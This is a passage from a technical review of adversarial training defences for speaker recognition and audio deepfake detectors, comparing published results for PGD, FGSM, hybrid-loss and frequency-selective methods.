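The min-max objective introduced earlier uses only perturbed recordings. Jati, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems*, trained on clean recordings as well, which gives

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[(1-w)\,L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+w\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

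The first term keeps the model accurate on ordinary speech, and the second penalises its mistakes under the worst perturbation the budget allows. Jati and colleagues set $w$ to 0.5. The loss $L$ is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct speaker. If that probability is 0.95 for a clean recording and 0.20 for its perturbed copy, the two losses are 0.05 and 1.61, and their average is 0.83. Nearly all of this loss comes from the perturbed copy, so the update mainly corrects the model's answer on that copy.

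With a batch of 128 recordings, a budget of 0.002 and ten PGD steps, one training step runs in this order:

1. The software draws 128 recordings with their speaker labels.
2. It holds the model's parameters fixed and starts each perturbed copy at a point inside the budget.
3. It runs the ten PGD steps on the perturbed copies, each step moving every waveform sample by up to 0.0004.
4. It runs the network on the clean and perturbed recordings, combines the two losses and updates the parameters once to lower the result.
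5. It throws the perturbations away, because the parameters have changed and the next batch needs new ones.

Ten moves of 0.0004 add up to 0.004, the full width of the budget, so a sample that starts at one edge can reach the other. Each update requires ten extra forward and backward passes through the network, and Jati and colleagues did not have the compute for more. FGSM needs only one, which makes it a tempting substitute.

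### Why training on a single large step fails

The objective requires the worst perturbation in the budget, which FGSM can miss. In the earlier one-sample example, its single large step jumped past the peak of the loss and left the recording easier to classify. Updating the model on such an example would do nothing to flatten the peak. Training can even make the problem worse, because bending the loss surface so that a single step overshoots lowers the training loss just as well as removing the weakness does. An attacker who takes small steps will still find the peak.

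*Adversarial Defense for Deep Speaker Recognition Using Hybrid Adversarial Training* (Pal, Jati and colleagues, 2020) describes a second problem, label leaking. The inner attack uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation contains information about that label. The network can then learn to identify the speaker from the perturbation and neglect the voice.

*Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Villalba and colleagues, 2021) reports a result that looks very much like label leaking. After FGSM training with a budget of 0.1, the model identified the speaker correctly in 96.1% of recordings under an FGSM attack of the same size, but in only 46.4% of clean recordings. Under BIM, a multi-step attack, it was correct on 37.5%. Joshi and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the attack. Label leaking would explain why the model did better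 with an FGSM perturbation than without one.

### What ten-step training gains

Jati and colleagues used 100 hours of English audiobook recordings from LibriSpeech, with 251 speakers. They trained on 90% of each speaker's recordings and tested on the rest. Their model was a small convolutional network with 219,000 parameters, and the attacks perturbed the waveform directly. Both the training attacks and the per-sample test attacks had a perturbation budget of 0.002, which gave an SNR of about 30 dB for FGSM and PGD.

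The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten runs. PGD-100 is PGD with 100 steps, and PGD-10 training uses ten. The Carlini-Wagner attack raises the score of the best wrong answer relative to the right one. Jati and colleagues ran two versions of it. One limits the largest change to any sample (ℓ∞), and the other minimises the total energy of the change (ℓ2).

| Training | Clean | FGSM | Carlini-Wagner ℓ∞ | PGD-100 | Carlini-Wagner ℓ2 |
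|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94 | 25 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| FGSM | 82 | 20 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Lipschitz regularisation | 96 | 44 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| PGD-10 | 92 | 73 | 58 | 43 | 9 |

PGD-10 training lowered clean accuracy by two points and was the only method that left the model with any accuracy under PGD-100, though the model still got more than half of the attacked recordings wrong. In this experiment, FGSM training lowered clean accuracy by 12 points, and the trained model did slightly worse than the undefended one even against FGSM.

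Lipschitz regularisation limits how fast the network's output can change as its input changes. For a clean recording and a nearby perturbed one, the method divides the change in the output log-probabilities by the size of the perturbation and adds a penalty if the ratio exceeds a set value. It improved accuracy on clean recordings, perhaps because the penalty reduced overfitting, but it took 2,500 epochs (passes through the training data), compared with 30 for the other methods. Jati and colleagues used only one iteration to find the direction to penalise. That may be why the defence helped against FGSM but failed completely against PGD-100, since a multi-step attack can move in directions other than the one the penalty has smoothed.

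Engineers routinely add noise to training data, so Jati and colleagues also tried training with white Gaussian noise on the scale of the attack budget. Clean accuracy rose from 94% to 95%, but accuracy under FGSM fell from 25% to 17%, and accuracy under PGD-100 stayed at zero. This fits the toy detector described earlier, in which random changes mostly cancel out while computed ones add up. Even a large amount of random noise can contain nothing like the perturbation an attacker would compute.

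The number of attack steps mattered less than the size of the budget. The PGD-trained model scored about 48% against PGD with ten steps, 45% with 20 steps, and 43% with 100 steps. This levelling-off suggests that running the same attack for longer would not do much more damage, although a different attack might.

The ℓ2 attack did more damage. Jati and colleagues suggest this is because training used only perturbations with a per-sample limit. However, the 9% accuracy is hard to interpret because the ℓ2 attack has no fixed limit on perturbation size. It searches for the quietest perturbation that changes the answer, so low accuracy means it usually found one, however loud. Jati and colleagues report an average SNR of about 75 dB for their ℓ2 examples. At that level, a typical sample changes by about 0.00001, far less than the 0.002 limit within which PGD-100 searched. Either PGD-100 missed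 many successful perturbations, or the ones that succeeded against the PGD-trained model were much louder than that average.

### Adding losses to the inner attack

Pal and colleagues kept the same data, the same kind of network and the same budget, and changed what the inner attack maximises. Their hybrid adversarial training adds three losses together with equal weight:

$$L_{\text{adv}}=L_{\text{CE}}(x_{\text{adv}},y)+L_{\text{FS}}(x,x_{\text{adv}})+L_{\text{M}}(x_{\text{adv}},y)$$

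The first loss is cross-entropy, which moves a recording towards the boundary with other speakers. The margin loss, $L_{\text{M}}$, comes from the Carlini-Wagner attack and uses the network's raw output scores. Maximising it lowers the correct speaker's score relative to that of the highest-scoring other speaker, and the attack continues until the other speaker's score is 50 higher.

The feature-scattering loss, $L_{\text{FS}}$, avoids label leaking because it uses no labels. It is the optimal transport distance between the network's outputs for a batch of clean recordings and its outputs for the perturbed batch, which is the least total movement needed to turn one set into the other. Moving one output to another counts as one minus the cosine between them. Suppose a batch contains one recording of Ana and one of Ben, and a perturbation swaps their outputs exactly. Both identifications are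 now wrong, but the distance is zero because the two sets contain the same outputs. An attack that maximises only this distance therefore gains nothing by swapping two speakers.

This may partly explain why feature scattering did poorly by itself. Pal and colleagues make the related point that the loss pushes outputs towards some unknown class but does not directly widen the gap between classes. The table shows accuracy in per cent, and the PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks use 40 steps.

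| Training attack | Clean | FGSM | PGD-40 | Carlini-Wagner, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.55 | 6.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| FGSM | 97.64 | 57.04 | 9.59 | 12.37 |
| Feature scattering only | 96.12 | 82.85 | 53.19 | 32.54 |
| PGD-10 | 97.30 | 88.78 | 75.55 | 75.34 |
| Hybrid | 97.68 | 90.06 | 78.84 | 78.52 |

The hybrid method scored about three points higher than PGD-10 training against both multi-step attacks and did no worse on clean speech. When the losses were tested alone and in pairs, feature scattering was the weakest alone but was part of the best pair against each attack, with cross-entropy against PGD and with the margin loss against Carlini-Wagner. Its perturbations apparently add something the other two losses do not.

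A defence can also look strong because of gradient masking, where it makes gradients uninformative and so stops gradient attacks without removing the weakness. Pal and colleagues checked for this in three ways. They found that multi-step attacks beat single-step ones, accuracy fell towards zero as the perturbation budget grew, and transfer attacks did less damage than white-box attacks. The transfer attacks, computed on the undefended model, lowered the hybrid model's accuracy by only a tenth of a point, to 97.58%. The white-box tests attacked the three losses separately and did not include an attack on their sum, which is the obvious adaptive attack on this defence.

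### Why two PGD-10 results differ by 30 points

The same PGD-10 defence reached 43% in one paper and about 75% in the other. Jati co-wrote both papers, and Pal and colleagues cite the earlier one for their network design.

| | Jati and colleagues | Pal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | Adam | Stochastic gradient descent with momentum |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.1, then 0.01 after 60 epochs and 0.001 after 90 |
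| Epochs | 30 | 200 |
| Weights on clean and adversarial loss | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 1 |
| Undefended model, clean accuracy | 94% | 99.55% |
| PGD-10 training, accuracy under PGD-10 | about 48% | 78.22% |
| PGD-10 training, accuracy under PGD-20 | about 45% | 76.62% |

The strength of the test attack explains very little of the gap between the two papers' results. The main results come from 100 attack steps in one paper and 40 in the other, but the gap is still about 30 points when both use 10 steps or both use 20. The loss weights don't explain it either, because doubling both terms only scales the update.

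The training schedule is the most likely cause. Jati and colleagues stopped after 30 epochs because the training accuracy had levelled off near 100%. That rule is sensible for ordinary training, but a network that has to fit new perturbations in every batch may need much longer. Pal and colleagues trained for more than six times as many epochs and cut the learning rate twice, which helps a network converge after its large early updates. Their undefended model also made errors on only 0.45% of clean recordings, compared with 6% for Jati and colleagues' model, and their FGSM-trained model did better than its counterpart on every attack that both papers report. This pattern is what one would expect if the shorter schedule left all of the earlier models undertrained.

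Neither paper varies only the schedule, so this remains an inference. The optimiser, learning rate and number of epochs all changed together, and details such as clip length may have changed too. Still, the gap between the two baselines is about nine times the gain from the hybrid losses. A new defence compared with a PGD-10 baseline trained for 30 epochs could look like a large advance only because it was trained better.

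### Larger budgets and a larger network

Joshi and colleagues applied adversarial training to a much bigger x-vector model. They pre-trained it on 6,114 speakers from VoxCeleb2, a large collection of celebrity recordings, and adapted its last two layers to identify 40 LibriSpeech speakers. They then trained the whole network on adversarial examples. The table shows the model's accuracy, in per cent, on 1,283 test recordings as they raised the budget for PGD training.

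| Training budget | Clean | BIM, ε = 0.0001 | BIM, ε = 0.001 | BIM, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 100.0 | 83.4 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| 0.0001 | 98.8 | 97.5 | 55.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.001 | 97.2 | 96.7 | 90.3 | 19.8 |
| 0.01 | 70.9 | 71.1 | 66.9 | 39.2 |
| Random, 0 to 0.01 | 75.5 | 75.8 | 72.7 | 39.4 |

Adversarial training worked well at a perturbation budget of 0.001. The model lost less than three points of clean accuracy and kept 90% accuracy under an attack that defeats the undefended model. At 0.01 it lost 29 points and still failed on most attacked recordings. Training with PGD at budgets above 0.01 did not converge. Drawing a new random budget for each update recovered a few points of clean accuracy, but not enough to make the large budget usable.

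The model trained with a perturbation budget of 0.001 was only 19.8% accurate when the attacker used ten times that budget. Adversarial training thus protects against perturbations up to roughly the size the developer planned for, and training against larger ones causes more errors on ordinary customers.

Single-step training failed less badly here than in the smaller networks. With a budget of 0.001, FGSM training gave 80.9% under BIM at the same budget, compared with 90.3% for PGD training. The loss may be close enough to linear over such a small range that a single step finds a nearly worst-case perturbation. With random budgets up to 0.01, FGSM training did better than PGD training on clean speech (89.1% against 75.5%) and under BIM at 0.001 (77.0% against 72.7%), but worse under BIM at 0.01 (24.5% against 39.4%).

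Joshi and colleagues also found a case in which adversarial training hurt. Under an FGSM attack with a budget of 0.1, accuracy was 93.4% for the undefended model but only 32.3% for the model trained with PGD at a budget of 0.001. One explanation is that adversarial training smooths the loss surface, so the gradient at the starting point stays useful for a single large step that would overshoot on the undefended model. A change of 0.1 is very audible, so this matters little for stealthy attacks, but it would matter for a login that no human hears. In the same study, defences that process the audio before it reaches the network kept more accuracy than adversarial training did.

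### From a list of known speakers to an unseen one

*Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) divides speaker recognition into verification, closed-set identification and open-set identification. Closed-set identification picks one speaker from a known group, while open-set identification picks the best match but rejects the recording if that match scores too low. The paper also distinguishes closed-set systems that enrol speakers after training from those that can recognise only the speakers in their training data. Jati and colleagues and Pal and colleagues tested the second kind, and both teams named verification as future work.

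A verifier's network usually learns by identifying speakers too, but robust classification doesn't guarantee robust scores. Suppose a recording scores 0.80 against its own speaker and 0.20 against the closest of the other 250 speakers, and a perturbation changes these scores to 0.45 and 0.40. The identification is still correct and the training loss has barely risen, but a verifier with a threshold of 0.50 now rejects the correct speaker. Cross-entropy training mainly discourages shifts in the embedding that could change which speaker scores highest.

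Another difference is that any wrong name counts as a success for the attacker in these experiments, whereas a fraudster needs to be accepted as one particular person. An accuracy of 43% under attack therefore doesn't mean that 57% of attempts to impersonate Ana would succeed. However, an impostor in a verification trial only has to raise one score above a threshold, rather than outscore 250 other speakers.

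Joshi and colleagues attacked their undefended x-vector system on both speaker identification and verification. A BIM attack with a budget of 0.0001 lowered identification accuracy from 100% to 83.4% and raised the verification EER from 2.20% to 48.89%. Part of the difference may come from the data, since the verification trials were drawn from VoxCeleb1 rather than studio-like audiobooks and used at most five seconds of each test recording. Still, a budget that is harmless in identification may not be harmless in verification.

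They did not try adversarial training on the verification task. Attacks on verification take much more computation, because the perturbation depends on the enrolment recording as well as the test recording. Each of the roughly 37,000 verification trials therefore needs its own perturbation, while an identification attack needs only one per test recording. Qing Wang and co-workers had already trained a verifier on FGSM examples in 2019. According to Joshi and colleagues, the main aim of that work was to reduce overfitting, and its tests of robustness were limited.

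The direct translation of adversarial training to verification replaces single recordings with pairs. Let $z$ be 1 if the two recordings come from the same speaker and −1 if not, and let $s$ be the similarity of their embeddings. The objective becomes

$$\min_{\theta,a,b}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x_1,x_2,z)}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\log\Big(1+e^{-z\,(a\,s(e_\theta(x_1),\,e_\theta(x_2+\delta))+b)}\Big)\right]$$

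where $a$ and $b$ are learned numbers that convert the similarity into a calibrated score. The inner attack is then the attack on a verifier's score described earlier. The difficulty is the number of pairs. A batch of 128 recordings contains 8,128 of them, and ten PGD steps for each would be out of the question, so a developer would have to choose, for example, the impostors who already score highest.

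A cheaper option is for the inner attack to maximise how far the embedding moves, whatever the enrolled speaker. If embeddings have unit length, the change in a cosine score obeys

$$\big|s(e_1,e_2')-s(e_1,e_2)\big|=\big|e_1\cdot(e_2'-e_2)\big|\le\lVert e_2'-e_2\rVert$$

where $e_2$ is the embedding of the clean test recording and $e_2'$ that of the perturbed one. If no perturbation in the budget can move an embedding by more than 0.1, none can change a score by more than 0.1, against Ana or anyone else. With the 20 invented calls used earlier and a threshold of 0.45, the attacker could then push one more of Ana's calls below the threshold (the one at 0.52) and one more impostor above it (the one at 0.41). Both error rates would rise from 10% to at most 20%. The bound also covers speakers who enrol after training, which a bound on 251 known classes does not.

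Training can reduce how far an adversarial perturbation moves an embedding to zero by giving every speaker the same embedding. The verifier would then have an EER of 50%, so the objective also needs a term that preserves the differences between speakers.

### Self-supervised encoders

In *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*, Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues (2026) trained three large pre-trained encoders, wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, in nearly this way. Their ten-step inner attack needs no labels. It maximises how far the encoder's hidden layers move, with most weight on the layers that move furthest. A second term keeps the clean representations close to those of the original encoder. They trained on 100 hours of unlabelled speech, then froze each encoder and trained a light classifier on its layers for each of four tasks, including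 speaker identification on VoxCeleb1. Finally, they refitted the classifier to move each clean recording further from the nearest decision boundary.

Their budget limits the total energy of the perturbation to 30 dB below that of the speech but doesn't limit the change to any single sample. This is more permissive than a per-sample limit of the same average loudness, because an attacker can concentrate the change in a few places. They ran four attacks with 50 steps and two restarts each, including two designed against the defence, and counted a recording as correct only if the model identified the speaker correctly under all four. The figures are speaker identification accuracies in per cent.

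| Encoder | Original, clean | Original, attacked | Robust, clean | Robust, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 87.6 | 0.5 | 83.6 | 37.7 |
| HuBERT | 90.6 | 0.7 | 86.8 | 41.5 |
| WavLM | 94.3 | 0.8 | 90.9 | 44.4 |

For comparison, Mousavi and colleagues also trained the whole wav2vec 2.0 model on adversarial examples for the identification task itself. This model reached 82.1% accuracy on clean audio and 53.0% under attack, about 15 points higher under attack than the encoder trained without the task's labels. But that encoder can be reused for other tasks. Training it took 18.9 hours on one graphics card, and each new task then took 0.37 hours, compared with 10.7 hours per task for full adversarial training. The reusable encoder therefore takes less total training time for two or more tasks.

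Two of their comparisons bear on how a robust verifier might work. Before the classifier was refitted, wav2vec 2.0 had 15.6% accuracy under attack when they stabilised only the encoder's final layer, and 34.8% when they stabilised all the layers. Classifiers of this type draw on several layers, and a stable final layer is weak evidence that the others are stable. When they removed the term that preserves clean representations, the movement under attack shrank by 93.2%, but accuracy averaged over the four tasks was about 30 points lower under attack and about 19 points lower on clean inputs than with the term. This is a milder version of the collapse described above. All four tasks were classification, so it remains untested whether the smaller movement would also protect cosine scores for unseen speakers, though the inequality suggests it should help.

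Little other recent work trains speaker encoders this way, and no work from 2025 or 2026 seems to adversarially train an ECAPA-TDNN verifier against modern multi-step attacks. Newer defences for verifiers tend to leave the model unchanged. *MDD* (2025) detects adversarial recordings with a diffusion model, and *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) tries to clean them. Wu and colleagues' 2023 overview already cited many more papers on purification and detection than on adversarially training speaker verifiers, for which it cited three. They also point out that adversarial training changes only the model's parameters, so a developer can usually combine it with purification or detection.

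Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tested adversarial training combined with input transformations against white-box attackers who knew the whole defence. Most transformations did not reliably improve on adversarial training alone. The exception was a method that clusters similar acoustic feature vectors and passes on only a representative of each cluster. Combined with adversarial training, it raised accuracy under attack by 13.62% over adversarial training alone and increased the computation needed for the attack about a hundredfold.

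## What does adversarial training do for a spoofing detector?

In some ways a spoofing detector suits adversarial training better than a speaker verifier does. Its task is the same in training and in use, separating bona fide from spoofed speech, so a developer can apply the min-max objective described earlier without pairing recordings or planning for customers who enrol later. However, new synthesisers keep appearing, so a hardened detector has to cope with unfamiliar spoofs as well as perturbations. The early studies tested only perturbations.

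### Training on ten-step attacks

The four researchers who attacked LCNN and SENet detectors in 2019 presented a defence in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Spoofing Countermeasures of ASV* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2020). They used a SENet and a VGG-like network, which is a plain stack of convolution and pooling layers borrowed from image recognition. Both networks took the log power spectrum of the first 600 windows of each recording as input.

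They first trained each network on clean recordings. In a second phase, they computed PGD perturbations against the current network for every batch, using ten steps of 0.5 and a limit of 5 per spectrogram cell, and updated the network on the perturbed recordings. Their algorithm uses only perturbed recordings in this phase, although they recommend mixing clean and perturbed ones in their discussion.

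The attack is targeted, so each PGD step should push the recording towards a chosen wrong label $\tilde y$ by lowering the loss for that label, with a minus sign where the step given earlier has a plus. Wu and colleagues printed a plus sign, which would move the recording away from $\tilde y$. Because they kept a step only if it lowered the loss for $\tilde y$, the printed version would discard nearly every step and leave the recording almost unchanged. Their attack did a lot of damage, so the error is probably only in the printed algorithm. With two classes, lowering the loss for the wrong label is the same as raising it for the right one, so the corrected step is equivalent to the earlier one.

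The rule for keeping steps weakens the attack a little, because after a failed step the next iteration starts from the same point, computes the same step and fails again. The standard method would continue from the new point, and the 2019 study also restarted it five times.

The table shows accuracy in per cent. The last three rows add a filter, explained below.

| Test input | SENet before | SENet after | VGG before | VGG after |
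|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.97 | 99.75 | 99.99 | 99.99 |
| Perturbed | 48.32 | 92.40 | 37.06 | 98.60 |
| Perturbed, median filter | 82.00 | 93.74 | 92.72 | 98.96 |
| Perturbed, mean filter | 82.39 | 93.76 | 93.95 | 99.24 |
| Perturbed, Gaussian filter | 78.93 | 83.72 | 84.39 | 87.22 |

Adversarial training barely hurt performance on clean speech and removed most of the damage from adversarial attacks. Wu and colleagues tested on the development part of the ASVspoof 2019 logical access data because its spoofs come from the same synthesis systems as the training spoofs. The evaluation part, where most of the systems are new, would have been a harder test.

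Accuracy is also a poor measure on this data, because the development set holds 2,548 bona fide and 22,296 spoofed recordings. A detector that called everything spoofed would be about 90% accurate. If the researchers used the whole set, the SENet's accuracy of 92.40% under attack means about 1,890 mistakes. Those mistakes could range from rejecting 74% of the bona fide recordings and accepting no spoofs to accepting about 8% of the spoofs and rejecting no bona fide recordings. An EER would have narrowed this range.

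The result has further limitations. Wu and colleagues describe perturbing the spectrogram but not rebuilding the audio, and they do not say whether they recomputed the test perturbations against the retrained networks. If they reused the old ones, the accuracies after training measure resistance to a transfer attack, which is much easier to achieve. *Voice Spoofing Countermeasures*, a 2022 survey by Khan, Malik and colleagues, adds that the defence was tested only against PGD and that adversarial training is less effective against unfamiliar attacks.

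### Spatial smoothing and the unaware attacker

The three filters in the table are forms of spatial smoothing, which replaces each cell of the spectrogram with a summary of the cells around it. A mean filter uses their average, a median filter uses their middle value, and a Gaussian filter uses an average that gives nearer cells more weight. Smoothing needs no training, and it raised the undefended VGG network's accuracy under attack from 37% to as much as 94%.

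Filtering works because PGD chooses the direction of change for each cell separately. Suppose that in a block of nine cells the attack raises five by 5 and lowers four by 5. A mean filter over the block reduces the change at the centre to 5/9, or about 0.56. Speech varies more smoothly from cell to cell, so the filter preserves more of it.

An attacker who knows about the filter can include it when computing the perturbation. A mean filter is a fixed weighted sum, so gradients pass through it, and PGD would then search for perturbations that raise or lower neighbouring cells together. If all nine cells rise by 5, the filtered value also rises by 5. Wu and colleagues' explanation for why smoothing works assumes that the attacker doesn't know about it, and their test perturbations match that assumption. An adaptive attack would have tested whether smoothing still helps when the attacker expects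 it. The paper also doesn't report how smoothing alone affects clean speech. The Gaussian filter lowered the hardened SENet's accuracy under attack by almost nine points, perhaps because that network had not been trained on blurred spectrograms.

### What label should a perturbed recording carry?

In Wu and colleagues' algorithm, every perturbed recording keeps the label of its original. This is uncontroversial for a spoof, since a perturbed clone is still a clone, but the right label for a perturbed bona fide recording depends on what the detector is for.

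The reason for keeping it is that some attacks make real speech look fake. Someone might tamper with Ana's call so that the bank rejects her, or with a genuine recording so that a court or newspaper dismisses it. A robust detector should still accept this speech because it came from a live human.

Now suppose Ben phones the bank and claims to be Ana. He speaks in his own voice, and software on his computer adds a perturbation computed to fool the speaker verifier. His speech is bona fide by the usual definition because no synthesiser is involved. If the perturbation works, only the spoofing detector could still stop him, and adversarial training that keeps the original labels has trained it to ignore small perturbations of human speech. A combined system should reject the call, but neither model has been trained to detect the tampering.

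Labelling perturbed human speech as spoofed breaks the training objective, because the inner attack can set the perturbation to zero. If every version is labelled "spoofed", the detector is most wrong about versions close to the clean original, so the attack would remove the perturbation. The network would then be trained on nearly identical audio with opposite labels. A developer who wants a detector to flag tampering has to require a minimum perturbation, or train a separate class or model for it.

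A third choice perturbs only the spoofs, which matches what a fraudster would do to the detector:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x\in\text{bona fide}}\big[L(f_\theta(x),\text{bona fide})\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x\in\text{spoofed}}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\text{spoofed})\Big]$$

The danger is a form of label leaking. Every perturbed recording in the training set is now a spoof, so the detector can learn the label from the traces a particular attack leaves. A strong inner attack limits this because it is computed against the current network and avoids traces the network has learned to detect. A fixed or single-step attack can't adjust, and the detector may look robust until it is tested against a different attack.

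Which of the three choices is best depends on the application. A newsroom checking leaked recordings needs perturbed speech to keep its original labels, because its threat model includes genuine recordings being falsely called fake. A bank that pairs its detector with a speaker verifier has a stronger case for perturbing only the spoofs and handling tampered human speech elsewhere.

### Training against several attacks at once

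Wu and colleagues trained and tested on the same attack. Kawa, Plata and Syga (2022), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Audio DeepFake Detection*, trained a detector on three attacks and adjusted how often each one was used based on the detector's mistakes.

Their data combined three collections with fakes from more than 100 generation methods. They sampled 50,000 fakes for training and 5,000 for testing, spread across the methods, so the test fakes came from generators the detector had seen in training. They removed silences longer than 0.2 seconds so that the detector could rely less on the silence cue described earlier. All attacks changed the waveform directly. FGSM used budgets of 0.0005 to 0.001 per sample. A ten-step PGD attack limited the total energy of the change, and the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) searched for a small change that just crosses the decision boundary.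 Ten volunteers rated the audio, and Kawa and colleagues set the mildest version of each attack at a level where the volunteers noticed no distortion.

An LCNN with 467,000 parameters had an EER of 2.27% without an attack and an average EER of 78.70% under the nine white-box attacks (three strengths of each type).

To harden it, they started from the trained detector, because training from scratch on attacked audio did not converge. For each update they drew one attack, or none, at random. The probabilities $w_0,\dots,w_N$, with $w_0$ for clean audio, then changed with the result. If option $i$ produced a loss of $\ell$, the update was

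$$w_i\leftarrow\tfrac15\min(\ell,1)+\tfrac45\,w_i,\qquad\text{then}\qquad w_k\leftarrow\tfrac12\,\frac{w_k}{\sum_j w_j}+\tfrac12\,r_k\ \text{ for every }k$$

where the fixed shares $r$ are one third for clean audio and an equal split of the rest among the attacks. With three attacks, each has a fixed share of 22%. If PGD is at that share and produces a loss of 2.3, the rule caps the loss at 1 and raises PGD's probability to about 27%. The fixed shares stop any option from taking over, and clean audio never falls below one sixth. When Kawa and colleagues removed both the fixed shares and the gradual update, the method did worse than choosing attacks at random, because high losses early in training left one or a few attacks dominating the draw.

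Adversarial training lowered the average EER under white-box attack from 78.70% to 12.47%, though the strongest PGD attack still gave 18.70%. On clean audio, the EER rose from 2.27% to 8.82%. Kawa and colleagues call this satisfactory, but a bank would probably disagree, since it would face nearly four times as many errors on ordinary calls. The sampling rule may contribute to the rise, because the detector makes few mistakes on clean audio and so trains on less of it.

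The transfer results show when that trade-off is worthwhile. The table gives the LCNN's average EER, in per cent, under perturbations computed on two substitute models. These are SpecRNet, a small spectrogram network, and RawNet3, a much larger network that takes the waveform as input.

| Audio | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.3 | 8.8 |
| Perturbations from SpecRNet | 20.0 | 13.1 |
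| Perturbations from RawNet3 | 5.7 | 9.6 |

The hardened detector does better than the original against an attacker whose substitute model resembles it. It does worse in eight of the nine attack settings when the attacker uses RawNet3. Nearly all of that loss comes from its higher error rate on clean speech, since the attack adds less than a percentage point to its clean EER. A developer who expects only transfer attacks from dissimilar models would do better not to adversarially train this detector.

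Kawa and colleagues adversarially trained only the LCNN and tested it on the same three attack types they had used in training. Their results therefore cannot show whether mixing attacks helps against a type the detector wasn't trained on, which was part of the reason for mixing them.

### Perturbing only the high frequencies

Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *I Can Hear You*, also tried adversarial training on the waveform, with a RawNet3 detector. It did not make the detector more robust, and it lowered performance on clean audio. Kawa and colleagues had made a detector more robust by starting from one that was already trained, so the training procedure or the network may partly explain the failure.

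To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues tested which frequencies the detector used by removing progressively more of the low frequencies from recordings. Detection of real audio held up until they had removed everything below about 4,000 Hz, and detection of fake audio until about 6,000 Hz. The detector could evidently classify most recordings from the high frequencies alone. The researchers call these frequencies imperceptible, which is too strong, because people can hear them and much of the sound of an "s" lies above 4,000 Hz. But speech stays intelligible without them, so an attacker can alter them with little harm to the message. A conventional phone line also cuts off most of the signal above 3,400 Hz, so a detector that depends on this band would lose its main evidence in telephone banking even without an attack.

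Their method, frequency-selective adversarial training (F-SAT), confines the training perturbations to that band. It splits the recording into the magnitude $|X|$ and phase $\angle X$ of each spectrogram cell, perturbs the magnitudes in the chosen band, and rebuilds the waveform:

$$x'=\text{ISTFT}\Big(\big(|X|+D\,\delta\big)\,e^{\,j\angle X}\Big)$$

ISTFT is the inverse short-time Fourier transform, which turns a spectrogram back into audio. The matrix $D$ is 1 on the diagonal for frequencies in the band and 0 elsewhere, so $\delta$ has no effect outside the band. PGD chooses $\delta$ to maximise the detector's loss on the rebuilt audio, so every adversarial example is a waveform an attacker could send. Training also uses the clean recordings, and both versions keep the original label.

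Zhang and colleagues trained on a new dataset, DeepFakeVox-HQ, with about 690,000 real and 640,000 fake recordings. The test set has roughly 3,000 of each, including fakes from social media and commercial voice generators that are absent from the training data. They report that the new training data alone improved accuracy by 33% on the unfamiliar part of the test set. Robust training then improved on RawNet3 by 7.7% on clean audio and 29.3% on corrupted and attacked audio. They credit F-SAT with a gain of 30.4% against spectrogram attacks and 18.3% against waveform attacks, which were not part of its training.

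A gain on clean audio is unusual for adversarial training. Part of it may come from the random distortions, such as noise, that Zhang and colleagues also added in training. The main results don't show how well the detector resists an attacker who knows which band it protects and perturbs only the frequencies below that band.

Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation*, tested that attacker on a related defence. Their detector passes features from the frozen encoder of Whisper, a speech recognition model, to a module that compresses them by different amounts for different recordings. During training, five PGD steps perturb the 4 to 8 kHz band of Whisper's input, a log-mel spectrogram, with a budget of 0.01. They trained on Chinese and English fakes from the SpeechFake collection and tested on commercial synthesisers absent from the training data.

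The effect of adversarial training on clean audio depended on which frequencies were perturbed. The EER was 1.19% without adversarial training, 1.28% with perturbations below 4 kHz, 1.15% with perturbations at all frequencies and 0.91% with perturbations above 4 kHz. In a larger version of the model, training with one PGD step raised the clean EER slightly, from 0.95% to 1.02%. Five steps lowered it to 0.87% but roughly doubled the training time, and ten steps gave 0.86% but more than tripled the training time.

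The next table gives EERs in per cent under white-box attack. The full system includes the compression module.

| Attack | Budget | Undefended | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.19 | 0.53 |
| PGD | 0.002 | 11.42 | 3.81 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 2.0 (total energy) | 15.85 | 5.24 |
| PGD below 4 kHz only | 0.005 | 22.10 | 7.93 |

The defended model resisted attacks better than the undefended one, even when the attacker avoided the protected band. Cui and colleagues take this as proof that the defence does not rely on gradient masking, but the test is too narrow to prove it. The PGD attacks used smaller budgets than the 0.01 used in training. The attack below 4 kHz used a larger budget than the ordinary one, so we can't tell from the table which band is more vulnerable. Nor can we separate the effect of adversarial training from that of the compression module. All the attacks perturbed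 the log-mel spectrogram directly, so an attacker who has to deliver audio might do less well.

*SONAR* (2025) takes the opposite view of high frequencies. Synthesisers reproduce this part of speech poorly, and *SONAR*'s detectors have a separate path to exploit this. To test how much high-frequency information ordinary detectors retain, *SONAR* trained simple classifiers on embeddings of audio that contained only frequencies above 4 kHz. The EER was 32.51% with embeddings from a standard detector built on XLS-R and AASIST, and 26.57% with embeddings from the *SONAR* version. The XLS-R detector seems to make little use of the band that RawNet3 relied on, so Zhang and colleagues' diagnosis may not apply to detectors with self-supervised front ends.

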